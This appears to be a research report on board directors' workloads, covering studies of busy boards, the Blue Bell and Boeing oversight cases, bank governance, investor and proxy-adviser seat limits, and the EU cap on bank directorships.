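Directors can also run short of time because they sit on too many committees at one company. Based on the committee hours estimated earlier, a director who has 250 hours a year for a company and sits only on its audit committee has about 183 left. Joining the pay committee reduces that to 130, and adding the nominating committee leaves 86 for board meetings, travel, strategy and any crisis.

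Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied what this does to a board's work. They call a board "internally busy" if most of its independent directors sit on at least two of these three committees. In their sample of 10,636 yearly observations of S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006, excluding banks and utilities, 57% of the boards were internally busy.

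They argue that directors are unlikely to find extra hours for another committee. A seat at a different company brings pay and prestige, but an extra committee at the same company brings much less of either. Directors therefore spend less time giving advice, especially since shareholders are more likely to sue them over poor monitoring than over poor advice. In a 2007 survey they cite, 84% of directors said they were spending at least somewhat more time on monitoring and less on strategy.

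| Measure | Change with an internally busy board | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chief executive leaves in a year | Up 1.5 points | 12.2% |
| Chance that the chief executive earns more than expected | Down 3.5 points | 50.7% |
| Share return in the three days around an acquisition announcement | Down 1.5 points | −0.75% |
| Chance that shares rise around the announcement | Down 9.8 points | 47.7% |
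| Tobin's Q | Down 0.11 | 2.10 |

Internally busy boards monitored managers better by most of the study's measures. When share returns fell by one standard deviation, the chance of a new chief executive rose by 3.3 percentage points at companies with such boards and by 1.2 points at others. These figures include voluntary departures as well as dismissals. Managers overseen by internally busy boards also seemed to manipulate reported profits less, but chief executives' pay did not follow performance any more closely.

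The results on acquisitions come from 776 deals worth at least $150 million each. The drop in Tobin's Q is 5.4% of the average, or about $540 million at the average company in the sample. It is nearly three times the drop that Fich and Shivdasani found at companies with busy boards, although their method was stricter.

The loss was mostly at complex companies. Q was 0.12 lower at a company three quarters of the way up the complexity scale and 0.02 lower at one a quarter of the way up. The scale combines the number of business lines and countries, research spending, and the share of assets that are not property or equipment. Research and intangible assets count for much more than the number of business lines, so the study's complex companies are more like software or drug companies than conglomerates.

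A board can avoid most of the loss by having at least one independent director who sits on none of the three committees. Companies with such a director had a Q 0.086 higher, which nearly offsets the 0.097 loss from an internally busy board in the same test. The benefit came from directors who had served for more than a year.

The published version, *The costs of intense board monitoring* (2011), added evidence that companies with internally busy boards spent less on research and received lower-quality patents. Faleye and colleagues think this is because chief executives who expect close scrutiny choose safer projects. If so, giving directors more time would not bring the innovation back. Society might also benefit if a company with a dangerous product took fewer risks, even if its investors lost money.

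The causal claim is less certain than the numbers make it look, because weak companies may need more monitoring and so give their directors more committee work. Faleye and colleagues reduce this problem by using board features from 1998 to predict which boards would be internally busy later. But one of those features is the share of independent directors, which affects company value in other ways if Duchin and colleagues are right.

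Committee work has grown since 2000. In a sample of 40 S&P 500 companies, the three committees met a combined 12 times in 2000 and 19 times in 2011, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*. The 2025 figures given earlier add up to about 18, so the number of meetings seems to have levelled off. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* raises the possibility that independent directors have fewer chances to question managers if they spend more of their time in committees with no managers on them.

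### Two boards that did not discuss safety

Most of these committees' work concerns accounts, pay and appointments, so even a hard-working board can fail to discuss a technical hazard. Two Delaware court cases describe how this can happen.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set much of the law on directors' duties. Under the oversight duty, often called the *Caremark* duty after a court case, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps the board informed about the company's central risks, and they must respond to serious warnings. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors make no such effort or ignore the warnings, but these cases are very hard to win. An honest attempt usually satisfies the duty even if it works badly.

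The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. A listeria outbreak killed three customers, and Blue Bell had to recall all its products, close its factories for months and raise emergency money on poor terms, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles. The shareholders alleged that tests and inspections had found increasingly serious problems before the outbreak, but the board had no record of discussing them.

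Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. A lower court had dismissed the case because it thought the complaint was about how well the company's reporting system worked. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, finding that following the food regulator's rules did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. It held that if a board makes no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue central to the business, a judge can infer that it did not act in good faith, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

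Boeing's board was much larger and busier. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane down. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2021) sets out the shareholders' account of how the board had overseen safety.

Boeing's board had five standing committees from 2011 until August 2019, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee, which was responsible for risk in general, received regular reports on ethics and compliance, reviewed the auditors' work and heard about legal investigations. But according to the complaint, it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of the aircraft's development until its grounding in 2019. It also left safety out of the audit plans it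 discussed in 2014 and 2017, although regulators had grounded Boeing's 787 after battery fires in 2013. A director who retired in 2011 said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

The judge let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds, the missing reporting system and the ignored warnings. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a separate claim about how the board handled the chief executive's retirement and pay. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the ruling as one of a series in which the court has found that independent directors may be personally liable after a product safety disaster.

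Neither court found that the directors had broken the law. Both ruled before trial, when judges take the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true, and Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. The evidence also comes largely from board records, so a board that discussed safety without writing it down would look much like one that never discussed it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), the law firm stresses that boards should document their oversight because shareholders can demand to see the records.

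In these rulings, the courts did not specify how many hours a board should spend on safety. Boeing's audit committee was busy with financial risks, so total hours were probably not the main problem. If its members had each worked another 50 hours a year, they might have spent them on the same subjects. A standing agenda item on safety and a manager required to report on it would have taken only a few hours a year. That might have been enough to meet the legal standard, but not necessarily to find the fault in the software.

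### Can more hours make up for missing expertise?

More hours are most useful to directors who know what to ask. *Corporate Board Attributes, Team Effectiveness and Financial Performance* (Payne, Benson and Finegold, 2008) treats knowledge and time as separate attributes of an effective board, alongside information, power and incentives. A board can therefore have plenty of time but too little knowledge, or the reverse.

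Extra time can make up for a lack of expertise, up to a point. Suppose a company sends its directors 300 pages before each of six meetings a year. A specialist who reads a page in two minutes needs 60 hours a year. A director who has to look up terms and reread passages might need five minutes a page, or 150 hours a year, which is more than half the time a typical director spends on one company. Careful reading still will not show a director without technical training what the managers left out of the papers.

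In the case of the 737 MAX, an engineer who heard that the software depended on one sensor might have asked straight away what would happen if the sensor failed. Directors without that background could have spent days on the papers without seeing why relying on one sensor mattered. The complaint alleges that many of Boeing's board seats went to political insiders or executives with financial expertise. But even an engineer on the board could have asked the question only if managers had mentioned the sensor.

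There is less statistical evidence on expertise than on time. According to Tung, Duchin and colleagues found that directors' expertise had no significant effect on company performance. But they measured financial expertise, academic posts, and jobs as executives or consultants at other companies, so their result is weak evidence on whether an engineer helps an aircraft maker's board. Masulis and Zhang found that distraction hurts acquisitions mainly when it affects directors with acquisition experience, which suggests that directors need both time and expertise. A director who knows little about acquisitions presumably contributes little to the decision even with enough time.

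Most committee members seem to lack specialist skills in their committee's subject. Akyol, Verwijmeren and a co-author studied the skills that US companies have had to disclose for each director since 2009, and found that on average 32.8% of a committee's members had a skill that matched its purpose. They also found that companies performed better when their directors had more skills in common, perhaps because directors who share a field can follow and check each other's arguments. If so, a lone technical expert may add less to a board than expected, since the other directors can only accept or reject that person's judgement. The board would also have no one to take over if the expert ran short of time.

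## Do busy boards handle serious risks worse?

Busy boards probably do handle serious risks worse at the largest banks, and several studies link busy directors to misstated accounts, pollution and data breaches. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on profit and company value, because serious harm is rare and companies often hide it. Researchers have studied banks most closely, but they disagree about the effect there.

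### Busy directors and bank risk

Bank failures hurt outsiders as well as shareholders. A bank borrows most of its money, much of it short-term, so a loss of confidence can bring it down within days and spread to other banks. Researchers can also estimate a bank's risk every year, from its share price or its loans, without waiting for it to fail.

*Bank holding company performance, risk, and "busy" board of directors* (Elyasiani and Zhang, 2015) studied 116 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 2001 to 2010. Those with busier directors had a higher Tobin's Q, higher profits and lower risk on all five measures, three based on share-price movements and two on the risk of bad loans and default. The method allows for the possibility that safe, profitable banks attract directors who are in demand, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

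Busy directors were no more likely than others to miss over a quarter of meetings. Busy directors who sat on the boards of both a bank and a non-financial company attended more of the bank's meetings than of the company's, so they may favor bank boards.

Kress, a law professor who used to work at the Federal Reserve, argues in *Board to Death* (2018) that lack of time is a particular problem for bank directors. They receive more reports than other directors and sit on more committees. Since the financial crisis they have also had more duties to oversee risk, which is the kind of work that directors do worst when they are short of time.

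Kress adds that bank directors don't get the usual benefit of sitting on other boards. In one study, busy directors improved a company's controls only if their other boards were in a related industry, and US law bars directors of large banks from joining the boards of other large banks. But that law doesn't cover insurers or fund managers, and Kress's own list of Wells Fargo's directors in 2014 includes one on the board of a life insurer and another at a group of investment funds.

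Kress relies mainly on three studies of financial companies:

- Adams and Mehran studied 35 of the largest US bank holding companies from 1986 to 1999. Tobin's Q was lower where independent directors held more outside seats.
- Cooper and Uzun studied 147 of the largest in 2006. One more seat per director went with up to 8.4% more risk, measured from share prices. That is a big change in workload, since outside directors in a separate sample of 500 US banking companies held about 2.5 seats on average in 2007.
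- Muller-Kahle and Lewellyn studied US lenders other than banks from 1997 to 2005. Those whose outside directors held more seats made more of their loans to borrowers with poor credit.

Martins and Mateus found a similar pattern among 72 listed European banks. Those with more independent and busy boards had worse share returns during the 2007–2008 crisis.

Bank size may explain part of the disagreement. The largest company in Elyasiani and Zhang's sample had $707 billion of assets, and by 2010 six US banks were larger, including JPMorgan, Citigroup and Wells Fargo. Kress infers that the study left out all six, whereas Cooper and Uzun included at least four. Kress also cites research by Cashman and colleagues, who found that busy directors were associated with lower company value in the S&P 500 and higher value at smaller companies. A well-connected director may help a mid-sized bank gain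 customers, but JPMorgan has little need for such introductions.

But size cannot fully explain the difference, because a sample of 147 American banks must also consist mostly of mid-sized ones. The studies also cover different years. Cooper and Uzun compared banks in a single year just before the crisis, when a bank holding many bad mortgages could still have a steady share price.

Elyasiani and Zhang reported that the link between busy directors and lower risk weakened during the crisis, while the link with better performance strengthened. Kress overstates this when he says the link with lower risk did not hold. Even so, it is not reassuring that busy directors seemed to reduce risk least in the years when banks were failing.

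### Wells Fargo, JPMorgan and PNC

Kress also examines three banks in detail. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. Some directors heard of possible abuses as early as 2005, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported them in 2013, but the abuses continued until 2016.

In 2014, nine of the bank's 13 independent directors held three or more board seats. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee, sat on the boards of three other listed companies and ran a security company. From 2012 to 2015 the full board met nine times a year, while the boards of the seven other most important US banks averaged 14 to 17. The risk committee met four to seven times a year, compared with eight to ten at the other banks. Risk managers had told the board that sales practices were among the bank's ten biggest risks, but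 the directors did not insist on a detailed plan to fix them.

JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades that one employee in London had built up. James Crown, who chaired the bank's risk committee, was also the lead independent director of the food company Sara Lee and the defense contractor General Dynamics. He ran his family's investment company as well. While the trades were growing in 2011, Sara Lee was looking for a new chief executive and preparing to split in two.

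Kress cites PNC, a bank that came through the financial crisis unusually well, as an example of a board whose directors had time for the job. In 2007, 12 of its 17 independent directors sat on at most one other listed company's board, and the chairs of its risk and audit committees were retired and sat on none.

These cases show how a lack of time could weaken oversight, but they are poor evidence that it did. Kress chose them knowing how they turned out, and does not look for busy bank boards that avoided trouble. PNC made its most important decision, to sell its mortgage business, in 2000, seven years before the date of the seat counts. Stephen Sanger, Wells Fargo's lead independent director, had only one other listed seat in 2014. JPMorgan's managers did not tell the risk committee about the growing danger in the trades until the press had reported on the trades, so Crown might have missed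 the danger even with more time. Kress accepts that less busy boards might not have prevented either scandal, and claims only that they would have been more likely to do so.

### Misstated accounts

Outside banking, most of the research on serious failures concerns company accounts. In *Does Audit Committee Busyness Affect Financial Restatement*, Bhuiyan, Opare and Ahmed studied 6,408 yearly observations of Australian listed companies from 2004 to 2015. Companies with busy audit committees were more likely to restate (correct) accounts they had already published. The link was weaker where committee members owned shares in the company. In *The Association between Audit Committee Multiple-Directorships, Tenure, and Financial Misstatements*, Sharma and Iselin (2012) found the same link at American companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave audit committees more to do. Masulis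 and Zhang similarly found a link between distracted directors and weaker accounting quality.

Other studies have had different results. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite an Australian and a Belgian study that found better financial reporting where audit committee members held more board seats, and a British study that found no effect. They also cite Tanyi and Smith, who found that the effect depends on whether the committee's chair and its financial expert are busy.

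The findings on fraud are mixed too. Kress cites a 1996 study in which companies were more likely to commit accounting fraud if their outside directors held more seats. But Ferris and colleagues found at most a weak link between multiple board seats and fraud lawsuits, and a 2009 study by Eric Talley found fewer lawsuits at companies with more directors on four or more boards. Kress replies that the Ferris and Talley samples consist mostly of smaller companies.

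Restatements are also an ambiguous measure, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds the error. A diligent audit committee may find more errors than a negligent one.

### Pollution, data breaches and injuries

Abebe, Jones and Acharya (2020), in *Busy Directors and The Occurrence of Corporate Environmental Misconduct*, followed 492 companies in the S&P 500 from 2007 to 2016, using a public database of penalties. Companies with at least one busy outside director were more likely to have broken environmental rules, and broke them more often. Taken at face value, the estimate means their odds of a violation were about 7.5 times those of other companies.

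An effect that large is hard to believe, and may come from how the study measures busyness. Kress reports that 33% of independent directors in the S&P 500 held three or more seats in 2016. If these directors were spread at random, only about 3% of boards with nine outside directors would have none of them. The study would then be comparing nearly all its companies with about a dozen unusual ones. In one place, Abebe and colleagues define a busy director as someone on three or more *other* boards. That definition would split the companies more evenly, but the result would then apply to a much smaller group of directors. The result also depends on the roughly 86 companies that had a recorded violation in the ten years, since about 82% had none.

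Abebe and colleagues also conclude that a good ethical reputation weakens the link, because the link was statistically significant only at companies that were not on a yearly list of ethical companies. But the estimates for the likelihood of a violation are almost the same, at 1.97 for companies on the list and 2.05 for the rest. The difference in significance may only mean that few companies were on the list.

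Hsu and Wang, in *Too Busy to Monitor*, studied data breaches at US listed companies from 2003. Of their 11,642 yearly observations, 255 had a breach that reached the news. Companies with busier boards were more likely to have such a breach. The result held when Hsu and Wang used the previous year's board data, and when they compared companies that had a breach with similar companies that did not.

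Hsu and Wang gave each company a score that is higher if it shares directors with many other companies, especially well-connected ones. A rise of 0.1 in the score raised the odds of a breach by about 40%, but the score can't easily be converted into seats or hours. It also measures directors' connections as much as their workload, and Brown and colleagues found that these can have opposite effects. Well-connected companies may also be better known, and so more attractive to hackers and journalists, although Hsu and Wang adjust for the number of employees.

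With the same adjustments, the estimate is 2.7 for independent directors and 3.4 for the whole board. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that it matters more whether independent directors are busy than whether the whole board is.

The closest evidence on workplace injuries concerns whether directors are independent rather than how busy they are. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) describes a study of the 2003 stock exchange rules that required most directors to be independent. According to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*, injuries and illnesses fell by 9% to 10% at companies that had to change their boards, relative to companies that already complied. The study used almost 35,000 yearly observations of individual workplaces.

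Companies that had to change began with about 4.4 more cases a year per 100 workers than the others, so they also had more room to improve. Another test of the same reforms found that injuries instead rose at companies that moved to independent boards. If independent directors make workplaces safer, their time probably matters too, but the study did not test that.

### Busy directors after an accident

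Busy directors may be more useful once something has gone wrong. *Board characteristics and firm resilience* (Croci, Hertig and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 disruptive events, such as interruptions to production or supply, that US companies disclosed in their annual reports between 2000 and 2016. On average, share prices fell 0.87% more than expected over five days, a loss of about $25 million for the average company. The fall was smaller at companies with busier boards.

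Croci and colleagues suggest that busier boards helped in the short run because busy directors are more talented and companies in a crisis need advice more than monitoring. Directors may also give a company more time once it is in trouble, as the research on rationing attention predicts. But the short-run benefit did not appear when a whole industry was in trouble, and busier boards had no stable link with long-run performance. The study includes only companies where something had already gone wrong, so it cannot show whether busy boards let more accidents happen.

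### Why rare disasters are hard to study

Suppose a company has a 1-in-200 chance of a serious accident each year, and a busy board doubles it to 1 in 100. If we observed 1,000 companies with ordinary boards and 1,000 with busy boards for a year, we would expect five accidents in the first group and ten in the second. But counts this small vary a lot by chance. The standard deviation of the difference is roughly the square root of the total number of accidents, √15, or 3.9. The expected difference of five is only 1.3 standard deviations, and researchers usually want about two before they call a result significant.

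To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the expected difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations. With *k* thousand company-years in each group, the expected difference is 5*k* and its standard deviation is √(15*k*), so the ratio is 1.29√*k*. The ratio reaches 2.8 when each group has about 4,700 company-years.

| Company-years in each group | Accidents expected, ordinary boards | Accidents expected, busy boards | Rough chance of a significant result |
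|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20 | 45% |
| 4,700 | 24 | 47 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 98% |

A study therefore needs about 9,400 company-years, or 19 years of data on 500 companies. If only 21% of boards are busy, as in Fich and Shivdasani's sample, it needs about 17,000 company-years, or 34 years of data. Six frontier AI developers would take more than 1,500 years to produce even 9,400 company-years. These figures are underestimates, because the calculation assumes that each year at the same company is an independent case and that boards differ only in busyness.

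Small studies that report a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. With 1,000 company-years in each group, the observed difference has to be about eight accidents to count as significant, although the true difference is five. The pollution estimate may be exaggerated for this reason.

Because disasters are rare, researchers study more common events. In Hsu and Wang's data, about one company in 46 had a breach each year, so about 2,100 company-years of data are enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But the boards that prevent ordinary breaches or small spills may not be the ones that prevent disasters.

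Near misses would provide far more data, but companies seldom publish them. A study of Wells Fargo in 2010 would have found no scandal, although the abuses had been going on for at least five years. If busy boards are also slower to find problems, their companies will seem to have fewer problems than they do until those problems become public.

Companies also change their boards after an accident. In September 2017, a year after its settlement, Wells Fargo replaced Hernandez as chair of the risk committee with Karen Peetz, who sat on no other listed board. A study using the 2018 chair would have linked the scandal to a director with plenty of time. Using the previous year's board, as Hsu and Wang did in one test, helps with sudden events such as a hack, but much less with misconduct that lasted more than a decade or with crashes like those of Boeing's 737 MAX, which was designed years earlier.

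## What limits do investors, proxy advisers and companies set on board seats?

Large investors in US companies generally accept up to four or five listed board seats for an ordinary director and two or three for a serving chief executive, including the seat at the executive's own company. They enforce these limits by voting against the re-election of directors who exceed them, although an American director who loses such a vote usually keeps the seat. Most large American companies now also set their own limits.

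### How a vote against a director works

Shareholders elect directors at the company's annual meeting. Pension funds and asset managers can own shares in thousands of companies, so they often buy voting advice from a proxy adviser, usually Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or its main rival, Glass Lewis. If a candidate sits on too many boards, the adviser recommends that its clients vote against the candidate or withhold their votes. The largest asset managers set their own limits.

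ISS's *United States Proxy Voting Guidelines* recommend that clients generally oppose directors who sit on more than five public company boards, as well as public company chief executives who sit on more than two boards besides their own. ISS opposes these chief executives only at their outside boards, not at the company they run.

According to ISS's *US Procedures and Policies FAQ*, losing the vote has little legal effect. At some companies the candidate with the most votes wins, so a director without a rival needs only one vote. Other companies require more votes for than against, but a sitting director who falls short stays until the board appoints a successor, and the board can often appoint the same person. Most large companies ask the losing director to offer to resign, and the other directors then decide whether to accept.

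ISS concludes that US directors who lose a shareholder vote very rarely have to leave, and that uncontested elections are in effect advisory. Canada is stricter, as the Toronto Stock Exchange requires companies without a controlling shareholder to have a policy that directors who lose a vote must leave.

### The current limits

The law firm Sidley's *Roundup of Director Overboarding Policies* (2024) found that investors' limits had converged on one or two outside boards for a chief executive and four or five boards in total for other directors. The table shows the most listed boards each firm accepts, including that of an executive's own company.

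| Firm | Ordinary director | Serving executive | Date of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 5 | 3 (chief executives only) | August 2026 |
| Glass Lewis | 5 | 2 | 2024 |
| BlackRock | 4 | 2 | 2024 |
| Vanguard | 4 | 2 | 2024 |
| State Street, S&P 500 companies | Company sets its own | Company sets its own | 2024 |
| State Street, other US companies | 4 | 2 | 2024 |

The ISS figures come from another law firm's chart, Weil's *ISS Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026). The other figures may have changed, because investors and advisers review their policies every year. Glass Lewis's limits probably stayed the same in 2026, since the main changes described in *Glass Lewis Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (Bell, Gartland and Grasso, 2026) concern arbitration, pay and shareholder rights.

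ISS has the most lenient limits of the five. It allows a director to hold five seats, which is more than BlackRock allows. Its tighter limit applies only to chief executives of listed companies, so a finance chief could also sit on five listed boards.

Even the stricter limits allow a lot of work. At the 275 hours a year estimated earlier for a large listed company, five seats take 1,375 hours, or about 34 working weeks. A chief executive with two outside seats would need about 14 weeks a year for them on top of a full-time job. A busy director with three seats is within every limit for ordinary directors in the table.

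### Investors want stricter limits, but ISS has not changed its own

ISS surveys investors and companies each year before revising its policies. Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season* reports that 165 investors, mostly asset managers, and 83 other respondents, mostly listed companies, answered the 2025 survey. That was about a quarter fewer than the year before.

On October 30, 2025, ISS (2025) reported that investors strongly preferred stricter limits on board seats, while respondents outside the investment industry wanted boards to have more flexibility. ISS described opinion as divided and left its limits unchanged for 2026.

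Companies and investors have different interests in these limits. A company that loses an overcommitted director has to find a replacement, while an index fund usually owns shares in all the companies where that director sits and should care about the director's combined effect on them. That effect doesn't always favor a limit, because a good director may add more in total by serving on several boards.

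ISS also argued that thresholds differ between countries, often because ISS follows local governance codes, and that aligning them would need careful thought. These differences are a good reason not to set one limit worldwide, but they do not explain why ISS could not lower the American limit from five seats to four.

In the same document, ISS did propose a change to how it classifies directors. In many countries it had treated some very highly paid non-executives as executives, who can face tighter limits on seats. It proposed to treat them instead as non-executives who are not independent, unless clear evidence showed that they did an executive's job. One stated reason was to avoid distorting the assessment of who is overboarded.

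ISS's next policy changes apply from February 1, 2027, according to *ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order* (Duman, 2026). Any new seat limits among them would take effect then, so the August 2026 figures hold at least until that date.

From 2027, Glass Lewis will replace its single set of recommendations with voting frameworks suited to each client, according to *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025). *Glass Lewis to ditch 'benchmark' or 'house' policies from 2027* (Governance Intelligence, 2025) reports that clients will be able to choose a perspective aligned with management, governance, activism or sustainability. ISS has begun to sell governance research that contains no voting recommendations.

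These changes will probably make the limits harder to predict. Until now, a director considering a fifth seat could look up what Glass Lewis would recommend. From 2027, the recommendation may depend on which perspective each shareholder has chosen, and those who choose the one aligned with management may well get a more lenient recommendation. Breheny and colleagues expect companies to be less certain how votes will turn out.

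### Companies' own limits

Between 2020 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 companies with a policy limiting directors' board seats rose from 68% to 85%, according to the Conference Board. In the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US listed companies, it rose from 44% to 56%. The Russell 3000 includes most of the S&P 500. Among its other 2,500 or so companies, which are smaller, we estimate that the share rose from about 39% to about 50%, so about half still had no such policy in 2025.

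Pressure from investors probably explains part of the increase. In 2024, State Street stopped applying its own limit on board seats to S&P 500 companies and began expecting them to publish a policy on directors' time that includes a limit. A company without such a policy now risks a vote against the chair of its nominating committee. Some of the new policies may therefore only put existing practice in writing.

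A company's own limit has some advantages over an investor's. The board can apply it before a director accepts another seat, whereas shareholders vote months later. The board can also ask about private companies, charities and the director's main job, and it knows how much work its own committees involve. But directors write the policy that restricts them, and they can make exceptions for a colleague they like. The usual company limit of four listed seats is no stricter than BlackRock's.

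### Do the limits work?

Investors do vote against directors who exceed their limits. Sidley reports that BlackRock did so at 297 companies in the Americas in 2023. If nearly all of these were in the Russell 3000, that would be about one company in ten. Sidley describes overboarding, or holding too many board seats, as a key reason for votes and recommendations against directors.

These votes are unlikely to remove many directors. Suppose a director would normally get 95% of the votes, but shareholders with 30% of the votes oppose the director for exceeding their limit. Support would fall to 65%, which is embarrassing but still a clear win. Even if the director lost, the rest of the board would usually decide whether the director stayed.

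The threat of a low vote may matter more than the vote itself, because results are public and directors care about their reputation. Some directors presumably turn down a seat or give one up before the meeting, and voting records don't show those cases. ISS updates its count of a director's seats if the director leaves a board after the company has published its meeting papers, so even a late resignation can bring the director within the limit. A small number of defeated directors is therefore weak evidence that limits fail.

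Directors at large companies seem to hold fewer seats than they once did. The share with three or more was 52% in Fich and Shivdasani's sample from the early 1990s and 33% in Kress's figures for 2016, though the samples differ. Limits on seats are only one possible cause. Audit committees also have more work than they did, and many directors were already refusing extra seats in the 1990s.

It is less clear whether companies benefit. The closest evidence is that share prices rose when a director's departure meant that a board was no longer busy, but this finding rests on only 18 cases. Hauser warns that a limit would also change who sits on the board.

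Limits on board seats may hurt small companies most. A director who has to give up a seat will probably keep the most prestigious ones, judging by Masulis and Mobbs's findings on attendance and departures. Large companies, which already get the most of the director's time, would then get even more. A small or recently listed company would lose the director entirely, and these companies seem to gain the most value from well-connected directors.

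### What a count of seats leaves out

ISS counts seats at public companies and mutual fund families, treating each fund family as one board. It does not count private companies, non-profit organisations, universities or advisory boards. A seat at an AI developer with no listed shares therefore does not add to a director's total, however much work it involves.

Most full-time jobs do not affect these limits either. ISS's tighter limit applies to chief executives and co-chief executives of listed companies, but not to interim chief executives or those who run private companies.

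ISS can accept a director with a much heavier workload than one it opposes. For example, it would accept a hypothetical director who runs a private company full-time (2,000 hours a year) and sits on five listed boards at 275 hours each and three private ones at 150 each. That adds up to 3,825 hours a year, or about 74 hours every week without a holiday. ISS would oppose a retired director who sits on the boards of six small listed companies at 150 hours each, or 900 hours a year in all.

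ISS's count also treats all listed companies alike, although banking law has its own limits. At the rates directors declared to the ECB in 2019, five seats would take 66 days a year at custodians or asset managers and 247 at universal banks of global importance, which is nearly every working day. The count ignores committee work too, so a director who chairs an audit committee uses up one seat, the same as a colleague who sits on no committee.

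ISS counts each listed subsidiary as a separate board, which may overstate a director's workload, since someone who knows the parent company may need less time to follow its subsidiary. But ISS will not oppose the parent's chief executive at the parent or at subsidiaries in which the parent owns more than half the shares. It also considers whether sitting on another company's board is part of an executive's job.

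### Why investors count seats anyway

ISS has a database that links directors to their boards, so it can easily count each director's seats. But it follows listed companies in about 115 countries, and it could not study the workload of every director before the spring, when most American companies hold their annual meetings.

US companies must publicly disclose their directors' seats on other boards, but only at companies registered with the securities regulator. ISS uses its own records to add seats at listed companies elsewhere. Nobody has to publish a full list of directors' seats on private company boards, so a rule that counted them would penalise directors who disclosed them and miss those who did not.

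Hours would be a better measure than the number of board seats if anyone could check them. The time that bank directors declare to the ECB has risen, but the forms don't show whether they work more. If investors required at least 250 hours, most directors would probably report at least 250. A director can't hide a sixth listed seat, but could swap it for a seat at a private company, which would lower the count of listed seats without freeing any time.

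Investors could make seat counts a more accurate measure of workload without asking directors how many hours they work. They could count a committee chair as an extra half seat, or a seat at a very large bank as two, since both facts are public. A weighted count would be harder to explain, and companies would argue over the weights. Complexity is also harder to judge than size, so most formulas would give a low weight to a young company with one product and a few hundred employees, even if the product were hard to understand and dangerous.

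Attendance is another public measure, and it comes closer to showing neglect. ISS opposes directors who miss more than a quarter of their board and committee meetings without a good reason, and calls poor attendance a primary reason directors fail to win a majority of votes. If a director's attendance stays poor for three years, ISS also opposes the chair of the nominating or governance committee. After four years it opposes the whole committee, and after five the entire board. But very few directors fail the attendance test, so it catches only the most serious neglect.

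## What do laws and bank supervisors require?

The most detailed rules on directors' time apply to banks in the European Union. The law caps the number of board seats that directors of large banks may hold, and a supervisor judges whether each new director has enough time. Some other countries cap the number of seats that directors of ordinary listed companies may hold. Unlike the investors' limits, a legal cap can stop someone from taking a seat.

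Most of these rules limit the number of board seats a person can hold, which is easy to check. A few set a minimum number of days, which is hard to verify. A suitability rule requires a bank or its supervisor to judge whether a person fits a particular board, which takes staff and information.

### The EU's cap on seats

The cap is in Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU law on how banks are run and supervised. Since July 2014, a director of a significant bank may hold at most four non-executive seats, or one executive seat and two non-executive ones. In answer to a question about the rule, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for bank supervisors, says the cap should leave directors enough time and attention for the bank, and so make the bank less risky.

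National law determines which banks are significant, based on their size, organisation and complexity. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) states that countries interpret the term differently, which leads to different outcomes. Article 91 does not cap the number of directorships that directors of other banks can hold, but they must still commit sufficient time.

The number of posts a director holds can be much higher than the number that counts:

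- Seats within one group of companies count as one.
- Seats at companies outside the group in which the bank has a "qualifying holding", generally at least 10% of the capital or votes, together count as one more.
- Seats at banks that belong to the same institutional protection scheme, an arrangement in which banks protect each other from failure, count as one.
- Seats at organisations without mainly commercial aims do not count. These include charities, churches, sports clubs and professional associations.

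Unpaid seats count the same as paid ones. Seats at private companies count too, although ISS ignores them. If a director has an executive post and several non-executive posts in one group, they count together as one executive seat.

A hypothetical director with nine non-executive posts can therefore comply:

| Posts | Why they count this way | Seats counted |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A and its subsidiaries B and C | Same group | 1 |
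| Companies D and E, in each of which A owns 15% | Qualifying holdings | 1 |
| A retailer and a software company, both unconnected to A | Separate commercial companies | 2 |
| A charity and a sports club | Not commercial | 0 |
| Nine posts in all | | 4 |

If this director became chief executive of subsidiary C, the group would count as one executive seat. The other three counted seats would then exceed the limit of two non-executive seats. The director would have to leave the retailer, the software company, or both D and E, unless the supervisor authorised one additional non-executive seat, which Article 91 allows. But joining ten more of A's subsidiaries as a non-executive would not change the count.

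The count may also depend on which bank does it. Suppose someone sits on the boards of banks X and Y and of three companies in which only X has a qualifying holding. Bank X counts three seats: its own, Y's and one for the three companies. On a literal reading, Y cannot count the three companies as one because it has no such holding, so it counts five seats, one over the limit. The EBA has been asked how to resolve conflicts like this, which can involve supervisors in several countries.

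### How the ECB judges a director's time

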